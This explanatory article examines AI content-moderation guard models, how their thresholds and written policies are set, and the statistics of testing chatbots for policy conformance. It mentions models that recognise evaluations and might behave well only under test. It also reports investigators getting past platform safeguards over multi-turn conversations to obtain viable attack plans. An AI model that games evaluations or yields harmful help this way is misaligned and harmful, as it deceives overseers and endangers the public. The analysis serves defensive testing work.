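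The table shows F1 scores for the 2,000 prompts. The last row gives the score of a filter that blocks everything.

| Model | Setting | Strict | Moderate | Loose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard | Tuned threshold | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 81.8 |
| FlexGuard | Rubric's boundaries | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 80.3 |
| Doubao-1.8 | Written rubric | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | Tuned threshold | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
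| GPT-5 | Written rubric | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 73.3 |
| WildGuard | Tuned threshold | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 70.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Written rubric | 70.8 | 68.0 | 66.1 | 68.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Tuned threshold | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 59.1 |
| Block everything | None | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 53.7 |

If FlexGuard is excluded, neither rubrics nor thresholds performed clearly better. Doubao with a rubric beat Qwen3Guard with a threshold, which beat GPT-5 with a rubric. On the replies, the three were practically tied, with GPT-5 averaging 77.4, Qwen3Guard 76.6 and Doubao 76.1. FlexGuard averaged 80.3 on the replies. Ding and colleagues report this as a 9.64% lead over GPT-5, but their table shows a lead of 2.9 points.

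FlexGuard's advantage seems to come from what its number measures. An ordinary guard model's score is its confidence that a message is unsafe, so a mild insult can score high if it is clearly an insult. Raising the threshold then lets through the doubtful cases rather than the mild ones. When the researchers trained FlexGuard's base model on safe and unsafe labels alone and tuned a threshold for each rule, it averaged only 64.3 on the prompts.

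The size of the lead is less certain. FlexGuard learned from a rubric with the same five tiers that define the correct answers in FlexBench, and a single model may have shaped both. Ding and colleagues report that the model that drafted FlexBench's labels agreed with human annotators on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of replies, and they give the same two figures for Doubao-1.6-Pro, FlexGuard's teacher. If this was the same model, both FlexGuard and Doubao-1.8 probably had an advantage over GPT-5. On public benchmarks with fixed labels, FlexGuard averaged 84.0 for prompts, no better than Qwen3Guard in its looser mode.

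The researchers also never steered the same model with both a rubric and a threshold, so some of the difference between the two methods in the table comes from differences between models, such as GPT-5 and Qwen3Guard.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic

Most of the models scored lowest on prompts under the loose rule, partly because fewer cases count as violations under it. Half of the cases in FlexBench are benign, and the rest are split equally among the other four tiers, so the system should block 50% of cases under the strict rule, 37.5% under the moderate one and 25% under the loose one. Precision falls as violations become rarer, and F1 falls with it. Ding and colleagues treat such swings in score as a sign that moderators adapt badly to changes in strictness, but poor adaptation can explain at most the rest of the drop.

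Suppose a guard model catches 80% of violations and wrongly blocks 10% of acceptable messages under all three rules. Its F1 would still fall from 84 under the strict rule to 81 under the moderate rule and 76 under the loose rule. FlexGuard's scores of 84, 83 and 78 are close to these, so it may have applied the loose rule as well as the strict one. Qwen3Guard's drop from 83 to 67 is too large to explain this way.

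F1 can also reward a useless filter. A filter that blocks everything has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to *p*, the share of cases that it should block. Its F1 is

2*p* / (1 + *p*),

which gives 66.7 under the strict rule and 54.5 under the moderate one. Some of the guard models got exactly these scores after tuning. Llama Guard 3 scored 66.67 under the strict rule on both prompts and replies. WildGuard scored 66.67 on replies under the strict rule and 54.55 under the moderate one. This suggests that tuning had turned the dial to "block all".

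That is an inference from the benchmark's composition, and a single match could be a coincidence. For example, WildGuard also scored 66.67 on replies under the strict rule before any tuning, but it can't have been blocking everything, because the same verdicts scored 77.54 under the moderate rule. Three other matches to two decimal places, however, are hard to attribute to chance.

Llama Guard 3's untuned F1 under the strict rule was 48.3 for prompts and 59.4 for replies. Blocking everything scored higher, so maximising F1 led to a threshold that no operator could use. WildGuard's result is stranger, since tuning cut its F1 on replies under the moderate rule from 77.5 to 54.5. The tuning may have gone wrong there, in which case the comparison understates how well an ordinary threshold can perform.

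Reporting recall and the false-positive rate separately would have shown all of this. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports both for a range of models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. An operator who knew only their F1 scores could not tell that Llama needs a looser setting and OLMo a stricter one.

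### How reasoning uses up the range of scores

A threshold is useful only if the scores vary. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard model for text and images, which reasons before giving its verdict, were at zero or one. When Na limited the model to blocking 1% of harmless content, its recall fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

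Suppose a guard model gives 300 of 10,000 harmless messages a score of 1, and the operator can tolerate only 100 wrong blocks. A threshold of 1 blocks all 300, and any higher threshold blocks nothing. Real scores may differ by tiny fractions, but that doesn't help if the harmless messages the model wrongly flags score as close to 1 as the harmful ones it correctly flags.

Na's guard model, ResponseGuard, gives a score in a single pass without reasoning. Its calibration error is only 4.3%, and it takes 68 milliseconds per verdict, compared with about 10 seconds for the reasoning model. The comparison is incomplete because Na doesn't report ResponseGuard's recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

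An earlier paper by the same author, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), reports this figure for text. Na trained a small single-pass guard model on the same data as a reasoning model. At a 1% false-positive rate, the single-pass model caught 44.8% of harmful content and the reasoning model caught 10.1%. The two models have different architectures, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

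*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that reasoning is the cause, because it compares the same models with and without reasoning. At a 1% false-positive rate, a version of Llama-3-8B trained for safety checks caught 40.0% of unsafe content without reasoning and 13.8% with it. The researchers also cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the probability the model assigned to "unsafe" at that point. In one example, the probability for a harmless message rose from 9% to 99% over the course of the reasoning, after which no threshold could distinguish the message from a real violation.

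Reasoning still improved overall accuracy, so it can be the better choice when an operator accepts wrongly blocking more safe content. At its ordinary threshold, the same Llama model with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe content and wrongly blocked 15.3% of safe content. A service that sends flagged messages to human reviewers might accept that error rate, but a chatbot that refuses them probably couldn't.

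Asking the model to state its confidence doesn't solve the problem. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, for a confidence between 0 and 100. At a 1% false-positive rate, its average recall was 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it. Using the probabilities of the verdict tokens instead gave 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it. On several datasets, recall from the stated confidence was zero.

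Hu found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for every model where the two could be compared. The two findings are compatible, because calibration concerns averages. If a model answers "90" for a thousand messages and is right about 900 of them, it is perfectly calibrated at that score, but a threshold can't separate the 900 correct answers from the 100 wrong ones.

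Chegini and colleagues also tried writing the threshold into the prompt, telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least a certain percentage sure. With reasoning on, requiring 90% certainty raised QwQ's recall on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%. This closed only part of the gap, and the models still generally did better without reasoning at strict false-positive rates.

FlexGuard also reasons before it gives a score. It may avoid saturation because it was trained to estimate severity, whereas the other reasoning models' scores are the probability of a verdict that their reasoning already supports. But Ding and colleagues report only F1, which would not reveal poor recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

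### One policy in two formats and four models

A written policy has no numeric setting to adjust, but changing its format can have a similar effect. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) tested a filter that stops programmers from pasting passwords, personal data or confidential plans into AI coding tools. The filter's 106-line policy contains eight categories, rules for when to allow, block or review a prompt, and 12 examples. The researchers gave the policy to the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model as prose, and then with the same content as JSON, a format of labelled fields that programs use to exchange data.

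The test used 927 synthetic prompts, including 368 sensitive ones that the filter should have blocked and 559 harmless ones that it should have allowed. With the policy written in prose, the filter caught 96.5% of the sensitive prompts and wrongly blocked 3.0% of the harmless ones. With the same rules in JSON, it caught 92.7% and wrongly blocked 1.3%, which means it missed about 14 more sensitive prompts and wrongly blocked about 10 fewer harmless ones. Reformatting the policy made the filter more lenient, much as raising a threshold would.

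Park and colleagues conclude that prose is significantly better because its accuracy was 96.8%, compared with 90.7% for JSON. But their other results imply an accuracy of about 96.3% for JSON. Perhaps they counted a harmless prompt sent for review as an error when calculating accuracy but not when calculating the false-positive rate. If that doesn't explain the discrepancy, the two formats were about equally accurate and differed mainly in strictness.

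Changing the model made a much bigger difference than changing the format. The researchers gave the same prose policy to three other models.

| Model | Sensitive prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range across the four models as 86.4% to 96.5%, which leaves out Llama. Llama did worst on both measures, so it was misapplying the policy rather than applying a more lenient version of it. Claude caught slightly fewer sensitive prompts than Ministral but also blocked far fewer harmless ones, so it may have applied the policy more leniently. An operator who changes models therefore has to retest a written policy, just as they have to recheck a number because of threshold drift.

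The comparison probably favours gpt-oss-safeguard, because the researchers mainly used that model while refining the wording. Some of the recorded errors are debatable. Five of the 17 harmless prompts that it blocked contained realistic, clearly labelled test data, but the policy requires the filter to block test credentials that follow real formats. Blocking those five prompts may therefore have been closer to the policy than classifying them as harmless.

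### Degree and kind

A number works better than words for setting how severe a message must be before the system blocks it, provided that the number measures severity. FlexGuard had the highest F1 under all three of FlexBench's rules, for both prompts and replies, and an operator can switch between the rules without rewriting anything. Words such as "serious" leave the cutoff to the model. Under the strict rule, GPT-5 with a written rubric scored only about four points higher on prompts than a filter that blocks everything.

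The evidence for this comes mainly from one benchmark, which probably favours FlexGuard. It doesn't support replacing a good rubric with whatever score is available. The rubrics for Doubao and GPT-5 did about as well as the best ordinary thresholds, so an operator without a proper severity score loses little by describing the levels in words.

Words do better at specifying what kind of content to block, and the case for them is much stronger. None of FlexGuard's seven harm categories covers an unreleased product plan, so no threshold on its score could have enforced Park and colleagues' policy. The text of that policy clearly mattered, because the same model caught only 60.1% of the sensitive prompts when given only a one-line instruction to classify them. *SafePyramid* gives guard models application-specific policies at the time of each decision, and a severity score alone can't apply those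 either.

A guard model that reads policies can be small. The four-billion-parameter model in *AdaGuard* scored 88.2 on policies kept out of its training, while Gemma-4-26B, a much larger general model, scored 88.8. The smaller model also selects whether to reason first for each policy, which saves time on the easy ones.

Many real settings involve both questions. A school might want to block discussions of self-harm methods at any severity but block insults only when they are cruel. It could define both categories in words and give each its own severity threshold.

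### Designs that combine words and numbers

The simplest way to combine words and numbers is to ask a written question and get back a probability. The commercial tool Jev works this way and generates no text. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,170 public software projects that use Jev for purposes including content filtering.

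*TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev and several open alternatives, mainly on customer support tickets and phishing emails. Jev was the best of these tools at applying a written rule that combined three facts to set a ticket's priority. But its accuracy varied across a range of 24 percentage points when the rule was reworded without changing its meaning, so a tool that outputs a probability can still be sensitive to how its instructions are worded.

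Jev was also underconfident on most of the questions, and acting on its probabilities sometimes gave worse results than taking its most likely answer. Suppose a missed violation is twice as bad as a wrong block, so the threshold formula gives one third. An underconfident model might give a score of 0.4 to a message with only a 10% chance of breaking the policy. The filter would block the message, although the model's most likely answer, "safe", was the better choice.

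*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) compared three ways to choose a threshold for such scores. The aim was to keep harmful messages within a budget, such as 5% of the messages allowed. The paper tested six budgets on each of 47 combinations of model and dataset, some of which involved document search rather than safety.

The simplest method sets the threshold equal to the budget, which would work if the scores were perfectly calibrated. With this method, the risk exceeded the budget in 42.0% of the cases where the researchers could measure it. With a budget of 15%, for example, Jev's risk was 3.3% on one moderation dataset but 20.8% on another. Tuning the threshold on separate labelled data exceeded the budget even more often, in 51.7% of cases, but by a much smaller margin on average (1.2 percentage points compared with 7.1). This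 is unsurprising, because a threshold that only just meets the budget on one sample will often miss it on the next.

The third method adds a safety margin based on a statistical test. Suppose *N* labelled messages score below a candidate threshold and *K* of them are harmful. If the true risk were exactly the budget α, the chance of seeing *K* or fewer would be

*p* = Σ<sub>*k*=0</sub><sup>*K*</sup> C(*N*, *k*) α<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − α)<sup>*N*−*k*</sup>.

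The method tries thresholds in a fixed order, accepts each one if *p* is at most 0.1, and stops at the first failure. It exceeded the budget in 7.8% of cases. However, it often finds no acceptable threshold. With a 5% budget, it found one for only 10 of the 47 combinations. Even if none of the allowed messages is harmful, the operator needs at least 45 of them to certify a 5% budget and 230 to certify a 1% budget.

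An operator should also consider the real traffic when choosing the budget. Roughly half of the cases in these datasets were harmful or, for document search, relevant. On a service where 1% of messages are harmful, a filter that allowed everything would meet a 5% budget.

*GuardianAgent* (2026) describes a design that treats kind and degree separately. Before an agent sends personal data, a model estimates how likely the action is to break a written policy. The system multiplies this likelihood by fixed factors for the sensitivity of the data, the recipient, the purpose and other circumstances, and compares the result with thresholds. If the result falls in the middle range, the system rewrites the message instead of blocking it.

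In a hypothetical example, an action that is 90% likely to break the policy and involves data with a sensitivity of 0.3 scores 0.27, the product of the two numbers. An action that is 50% likely to break it and involves data with a sensitivity of 0.8 scores 0.40. The operator can read and change the sensitivity values, which is harder when a model gives a single overall risk score. A tester can also find out whether the likelihood or the sensitivity caused a wrong decision by checking the likelihood against the policy and the sensitivity against the operator's priorities.

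Another option is a fast numeric filter followed by a slower reasoning model, as OpenAI does with Safety Reasoner. Na proposes running a single-pass guard model on every reply and passing uncertain cases to a reasoning model or a person. When ResponseGuard passed on the least certain half of its cases, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. In this design, the numeric threshold determines which messages get a second check. The reasoning model only has to give a verdict, so it matters less that its scores are nearly all zero or one.

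## Whether a test result can be trusted

Suppose the clinic chain sends its chatbot 300 requests for a diagnosis, and the chatbot correctly declines them all. Sceptics argue that the clinic still can't conclude that the rule works, because the result covers only the messages it sent. They say that no number of such tests can certify the system.

### The case against testing outputs

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) formalises the argument using the theory of black-box testing, in which a tester sees only inputs and outputs. One chatbot might always follow the clinic's rule, while another follows it only when a message looks like a test. Both give the same replies to any set of recognisable tests, so no analysis of those replies can reveal which chatbot the clinic has, however many such tests it sends.

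A chatbot can behave better in tests than in use even if it can't detect tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers models that fail only on inputs with a feature rare in tests but common in use, such as toxic language. Suppose the clinic's chatbot breaks the rule only when a user is abusive. If one in 10,000 test messages is abusive, 300 tests have a 97% chance of containing none. The clinic would probably find no violations even if 5% of its real users were abusive.

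Models may also recognise when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

The sceptics are right about what a finite test can prove, but part of their argument concerns a harder question than the operator's. *Alignment Verifiability* is about the values a model has learned, whereas an operator testing conformance only needs to know what the system does. If a clinic's chatbot never diagnoses real patients, it conforms to a policy against diagnosis whatever values the model has learned.

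The clinic can also have people check the outcomes of a random sample of last month's real conversations instead of using artificial tests. The chatbot had no test to recognise, and any feature common in real use will be common in the sample. This gives a valid estimate of how often the chatbot failed that month, regardless of how the model works internally. It doesn't cover changes since then, and it finds failures only after users have encountered them, so the clinic still needs tests before each release.

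According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, passing a finite test doesn't establish the mechanism behind the behaviour, but such tests are still essential for quick screening and for deciding what to investigate more closely. They can also disprove conformance, since one confirmed failure shows that a system doesn't always follow its policy, though confirming a failure takes more work than it might seem.

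### From 312 apparent failures to 19

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* presents LEST, a method that turns a developer's published safety claims into tests. Researchers at Oregon State University applied it to the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which describe each model's expected behaviour and test results. They looked at self-harm, violence and bias.

Only 29 of the 56 safety claims identified in the study could be tested by sending prompts. Of the other 27, 18 concerned internal behaviour or evaluations that an outsider can't repeat, six were about one component in isolation, such as a guardrail, and three were too vague to test with any prompt. The testable claims included 20 of the 31 about Claude but only nine of the 25 about GPT-5.5.

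They then took 97 prompts on the same subjects from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of unsafe requests, but these tested only 17 of the 29 claims. A benchmark can therefore contain dozens of prompts about violence and still not test what a developer has claimed about it.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. The researchers then used software to reword the prompts into 1,836 variants, for example by substituting synonyms, inserting adverbs or naming a different group of people. Three guard models voted on whether each reply refused or complied, and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but apparently complied with a variant. Three researchers reviewed all 312.

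| Result of the review | Cases |
|---|---|
| The rewording had removed the harmful intent | 159 |
| The reply didn't really comply | 94 |
| The reviewers couldn't tell or couldn't agree | 40 |
| Confirmed failure | 19 |

Of the apparent failures, 253 were false alarms and 40 remain unresolved. Even if all 40 were real failures, 81% of the apparent failures would have been false alarms.

In a sample of 150 reworded requests, 89% kept the harmful intent, but only 28% of the 312 cases flagged as failures clearly did. The difference arises because the test flags requests the model answers, and a good model answers the harmless ones while refusing most of the harmful ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reworded requests accidentally become harmless, as when "Write a threat to my landlord" turns into "Write a warning to my landlord". If the model answers those 100 and wrongly answers five of the other 900,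 the tester sees 105 apparent failures, of which 100 are the tester's own mistakes. A better model would wrongly answer fewer of the 900, so false alarms would make up a larger share of its apparent failures.

The 19 confirmed cases are a minimum, because nobody reviewed the replies that the guard models had labelled as refusals. The cases were concentrated in 11 of the 167 pairs of a model and an original prompt that were eligible for the comparison.

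Refusal was the right measure for 11 of the testable claims. The prompts covered nine of these, and the confirmed failures contradicted six of the nine. The count of six depends on how one reads the claims. In a passage about a benchmark for social bias, Claude's system card states that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Claude refused a request for slurs against one ethnic group, but when asked about another group, it gave a list and presented it as useful for education or content moderation. It did the same in four further runs. The failure is real, but a defender could say that the claim described only the benchmark's results. The researchers agreed only moderately about which claims a failure to refuse would contradict, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

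LEST labels a claim "not covered" if none of the prompts tested it. If the tests found no evidence against a claim, LEST labels it "no counterexample observed", never "verified". Operators could use both labels for their own policies. They would also have to add their own instructions and filters, because the researchers tested both models without a system prompt.

### How many cases a test needs

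If a system fails at rate θ and the cases are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is

(1 − θ)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance that it passes 300 independent test cases is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. A clinic whose chatbot declined all 300 test requests for a diagnosis can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. If 10,000 patients a month asked for a diagnosis, that rate would still allow up to about 100 failures. When *n* cases produce no failures, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is close to 3/*n*.

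| Cases with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure in 300 cases raises the limit to about 1.6%. The clinic would need 473 cases to claim a failure rate below 1% with one failure.

These limits apply to one rule at a time. An operator who wants to be 95% confident about all 20 rules in a policy together needs about 600 clean cases per rule. The limits also assume that the operator reports every run. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate 300-case tests, so a team that kept testing until it got a clean result could easily mislead itself. The operator should choose the number of cases in advance.

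Comparing two versions also takes more cases than testers might expect. In the worked example on threshold drift, an update raised the share of harmless messages blocked from 0.6% to 2.3%. If the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real change, the number of cases needed per version is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

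With *p*<sub>1</sub> = 0.006 and *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.023, this gives about 770, so 800 is a sensible target. The tester would then expect about five blocks before the update and 18 after it.

Running both versions of the filter on the same messages can reduce the number of messages needed. If the filter's verdicts are stable and the update only adds blocks, about 470 messages should be enough, because six or more changes in one direction and none in the other would be unlikely by chance. Choosing messages that scored just below the threshold reduces the number much further, but the result no longer estimates the block rate for ordinary traffic.

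### Running the same prompt again

Repeated runs of the same prompt do not always count as separate cases. Suppose the clinic sends 30 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. If each prompt either always fails or never does, the nine repeats of each prompt add no information, and the overall failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). New prompts are usually more useful than repeats for estimating an overall failure rate.

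Running each prompt only once can hide intermittent failures. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 95% chance of passing a single run and a 60% chance of passing all ten runs if it is repeated. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) treats each run as a trial with some probability of failure. Broadwater found that models with similar scores on a conventional test, which ran each prompt three times at temperature 0, had substantially different failure rates when prompts were run more times. Broadwater cautions that repeated runs may not be independent, for instance because they share server conditions, so the usual error bounds may be too narrow.

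*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often identical requests get different outcomes. Four small downloadable models responded to 876 harmful prompts, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table gives the share of prompts whose label changed at least once in five runs.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
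|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Some of these changes came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to each of 154 prompts, but the judge labelled those replies inconsistently for nine of the prompts. For Llama, this happened with only one prompt out of 643. The middle category, partial compliance, also inflates the figures. Across all temperatures, an average of 24.9% of prompts changed label, but this falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal.

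Larger models may respond more consistently, though LEST found a lot of variation in two recent commercial models. When the researchers reran the prompts behind the 312 apparent failures, the guard models labelled about 80% of the new replies as compliant. An operator who reran a failed test once and saw it pass could therefore wrongly dismiss the original failure.

Larsen recommends taking the majority label over several runs, with more runs at higher temperatures. At temperature 1, a single run of Llama matched the majority label from five runs for 90.3% of prompts. But a majority vote is a poor measure for a strict rule. If the clinic's chatbot diagnoses a sore throat in two runs out of five, the majority label is "declined", but 40% of patients who ask will get a diagnosis. For such a rule, the tester should report the share of runs that failed.

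Repeating a test is most useful near the boundary of a policy. In Larsen's tests, 89% of copyright requests had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

These calculations assume that the tester knows which replies failed. A tester with thousands of replies usually relies on a judge, whose mistakes change the measured rate. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compared six judges on about 350 prompts in six languages and found them less reliable on subjective criteria and in regulated fields.

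If people have labelled some of the same replies, the tester can correct for these mistakes on average. Let *r* be the share of replies that the judge flags, *t* the share of real failures that it flags, and *f* the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. The true failure rate θ satisfies *r* = θ*t* + (1 − θ)*f*, so

θ = (*r* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives this formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests.

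Suppose a judge flags 80 of the clinic's 1,000 test replies. Staff then label a separate calibration set. The judge flags 90 of the 100 replies that staff consider failures and ten of the 200 that they consider acceptable, so *t* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.05. The corrected failure rate is

(0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 3.5%.

The raw failure rate of 8% was more than twice the corrected rate. About 48 of the 80 flagged replies were probably false alarms, because this judge would flag 5% of replies even from a perfect chatbot.

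The corrected rate is uncertain because staff labelled only a sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate an interval from the approximate variance

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + θ²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − θ)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*<sub>0</sub>] / (*t* − *f*)².

Here *n* is the number of test replies, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the numbers of failures and acceptable replies in the calibration set. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the clinic's 95% interval runs from 0% to about 7%, so the clinic can't rule out a failure rate of zero.

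When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from *f*, so staff should label more acceptable replies. If they labelled 2,000 and the judge again wrongly flagged 5%, the interval would narrow to between 1.4% and 6.0%. Labelling more failures would hardly narrow it. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a small pilot set and using its results to decide which kind of reply to label next.

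The correction is unreliable if the judge is poor. If a judge flags 55% of failures and 45% of acceptable replies, the correction divides by the difference between those rates, 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate shifts the corrected rate by ten points. Some safety judges may be about this bad under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 6,442 samples from adversarial tests and found that the judges were on average only slightly better than chance.

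A good judge can also give misleading results if its error rates change. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the failure rate differs between the test and the calibration set, provided the judge's error rates depend only on whether a reply failed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that they can also depend on which model wrote the reply. On biology questions, *t* − *f* for one judge was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for those from Gemma 3. In one comparison of the two models, applying the same error rates to both made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence.

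The clinic could have this problem when it replaces its main model. Suppose the new model's failure rate is also 3.5%, but its wordier refusals lead the judge to flag 8% of acceptable replies instead of 5%. The judge would flag 10.9% of all replies, and the old correction would give a failure rate of 6.9%. The clinic would conclude that failures had almost doubled when only the style of the refusals had changed. It therefore needs a new labelled sample each time it replaces the main model.

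### One classifier as filter and judge

If a tester uses the same guard model as both output filter and judge, with the same input and threshold, the judge will miss every harmful reply that the filter missed. Suppose the main model writes 1,000 harmful replies and the filter blocks 900 of them. The judge will label the remaining 100 as safe, and the test will find no failures. A judge that caught 90% of harmful replies, and whose errors were independent of the filter's, would find 90 of those 100.

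The correction formula wouldn't fix this if the clinic used an ordinary calibration set, because the classifier catches 90% of harmful replies in general but none of the ones it already missed as the filter. The calibration set should therefore contain only replies that got through the complete system.

Using another model as the judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the guard model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, warns of a conflict of interest when a model, or a close relative of it, judges filtered versions of that model. Alloula and colleagues found that judges tend to fall back on their trained priors, so even an unrelated judge may repeat the guard model's mistakes under an unusual policy. Using the same classifier as both guard and judge can also inflate the failure rate. This probably happened in the study of 48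 guardrail configurations, where the judge seems to have counted refusals as harmful.

LEST also used the guard model WildGuard twice, first to remove reworded prompts that it classified as harmless and later as one of the three judges. This probably had little effect, since WildGuard removed only 13 prompts, the other two judges could outvote it, and people reviewed every apparent failure.

### Tests that stop after one message

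In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four provided information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point by refusing, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them. GAO confirmed with experts that the plans were viable. It noted that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms had assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months.

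*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators' opening prompts failed on all four platforms. A test that stopped after one message would have recorded four passes.

Scoring each reply separately can also hide the failure of a whole conversation. An official told FedScoop (*Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, 2026) that one company had sorted its responses to more than 300 of GAO's prompts into three roughly equal groups: harmless answers, refusals, and redirections to something less harmful. According to Brinsa, OpenAI said in its letter to GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found three (0.9%) that fell short of its current policy. Yet the conversation as a whole gave the investigators what they wanted.

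If each reply has an independent 1% chance of failing, a conversation with 100 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one failure. Violations are harder to detect when every reply is acceptable by itself but together they add up to something the policy prohibits. Counting failed replies can't detect these violations, and neither can a guard model that reads only the latest message.

The tests are limited evidence of conformance. GAO tested each platform once, with two platforms in each of two scenarios, so the results can't establish a failure rate or rank the platforms. GAO also assessed whether the information was usable, not whether each reply broke the company's policy. If OpenAI's count is right, most of ChatGPT's individual replies followed the policy, and the weakness may lie partly in a policy that doesn't account for the combined effect of replies in a conversation. All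 four companies said their products had improved since the tests.

An operator can still apply the lesson to harmless subjects. After the chatbot declines to diagnose a sore throat, a tester could ask what doctors usually look for, then which of those signs matter most, and then whether white spots settle the question. The conversation fails if the user ends up with a diagnosis, even if no single reply states one. The tester should decide beforehand when to stop. According to Brinsa, GAO planned to end a test once a platform gave potentially usable information or after 24 working hours without it. Each conversation counts as one test, so a 1% limit requires about 300 clean conversations rather than 300 clean replies.

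The tester must also decide when to record the outcome. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the covert account after testing ended, and that parts of the chat history disappeared on two other platforms. GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions. A failing reply should still count as a failure if it is removed a day later, provided the user could have copied it before then.

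### What a conformance report should state

Six US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026). An auditor or customer can assess a claim of conformance only if the operator reports exactly what it tested. The clinic's report might contain the following entries (the results are invented).

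| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Versions | The model names returned with the responses, the test dates, and the policy text of 20 November. The platform doesn't disclose the filter's version. |
| Configurations | The live configuration in full, including streaming, region and account type. Ten others, tested only with plainly prohibited requests. |
| Cases | 1,000 requests for a diagnosis and 900 permitted requests, drawn at random from November's English traffic and replayed. |
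| Oracle | The judge's name, version and prompt. Staff labelled 100 failures and 2,000 acceptable replies that had passed the filter. The judge flagged 90% of the failures and 5% of the acceptable replies. |
| Prohibited requests | The judge flagged 8.0% of replies. The corrected failure rate is 3.5%, with a 95% interval of 1.4% to 6.0%. |
| Permitted requests | Staff checked all 900 replies. The chatbot wrongly refused 1.0%, with a 95% interval of 0.5% to 1.9%. |
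| No counterexample observed | Recommending prescriptions. Staff found no failures in 300 requests, so the rate is below 1.0% at 95% confidence. |
| Not covered | Attachments, other languages, conversations longer than ten messages, and filter outages. |

Account type belongs in the list because it can change which rules apply. According to Brinsa, the company behind Grok told GAO that it has separate moderation policies for registered, paid US accounts. A test from a developer's paid account may therefore be poor evidence of what other users get.

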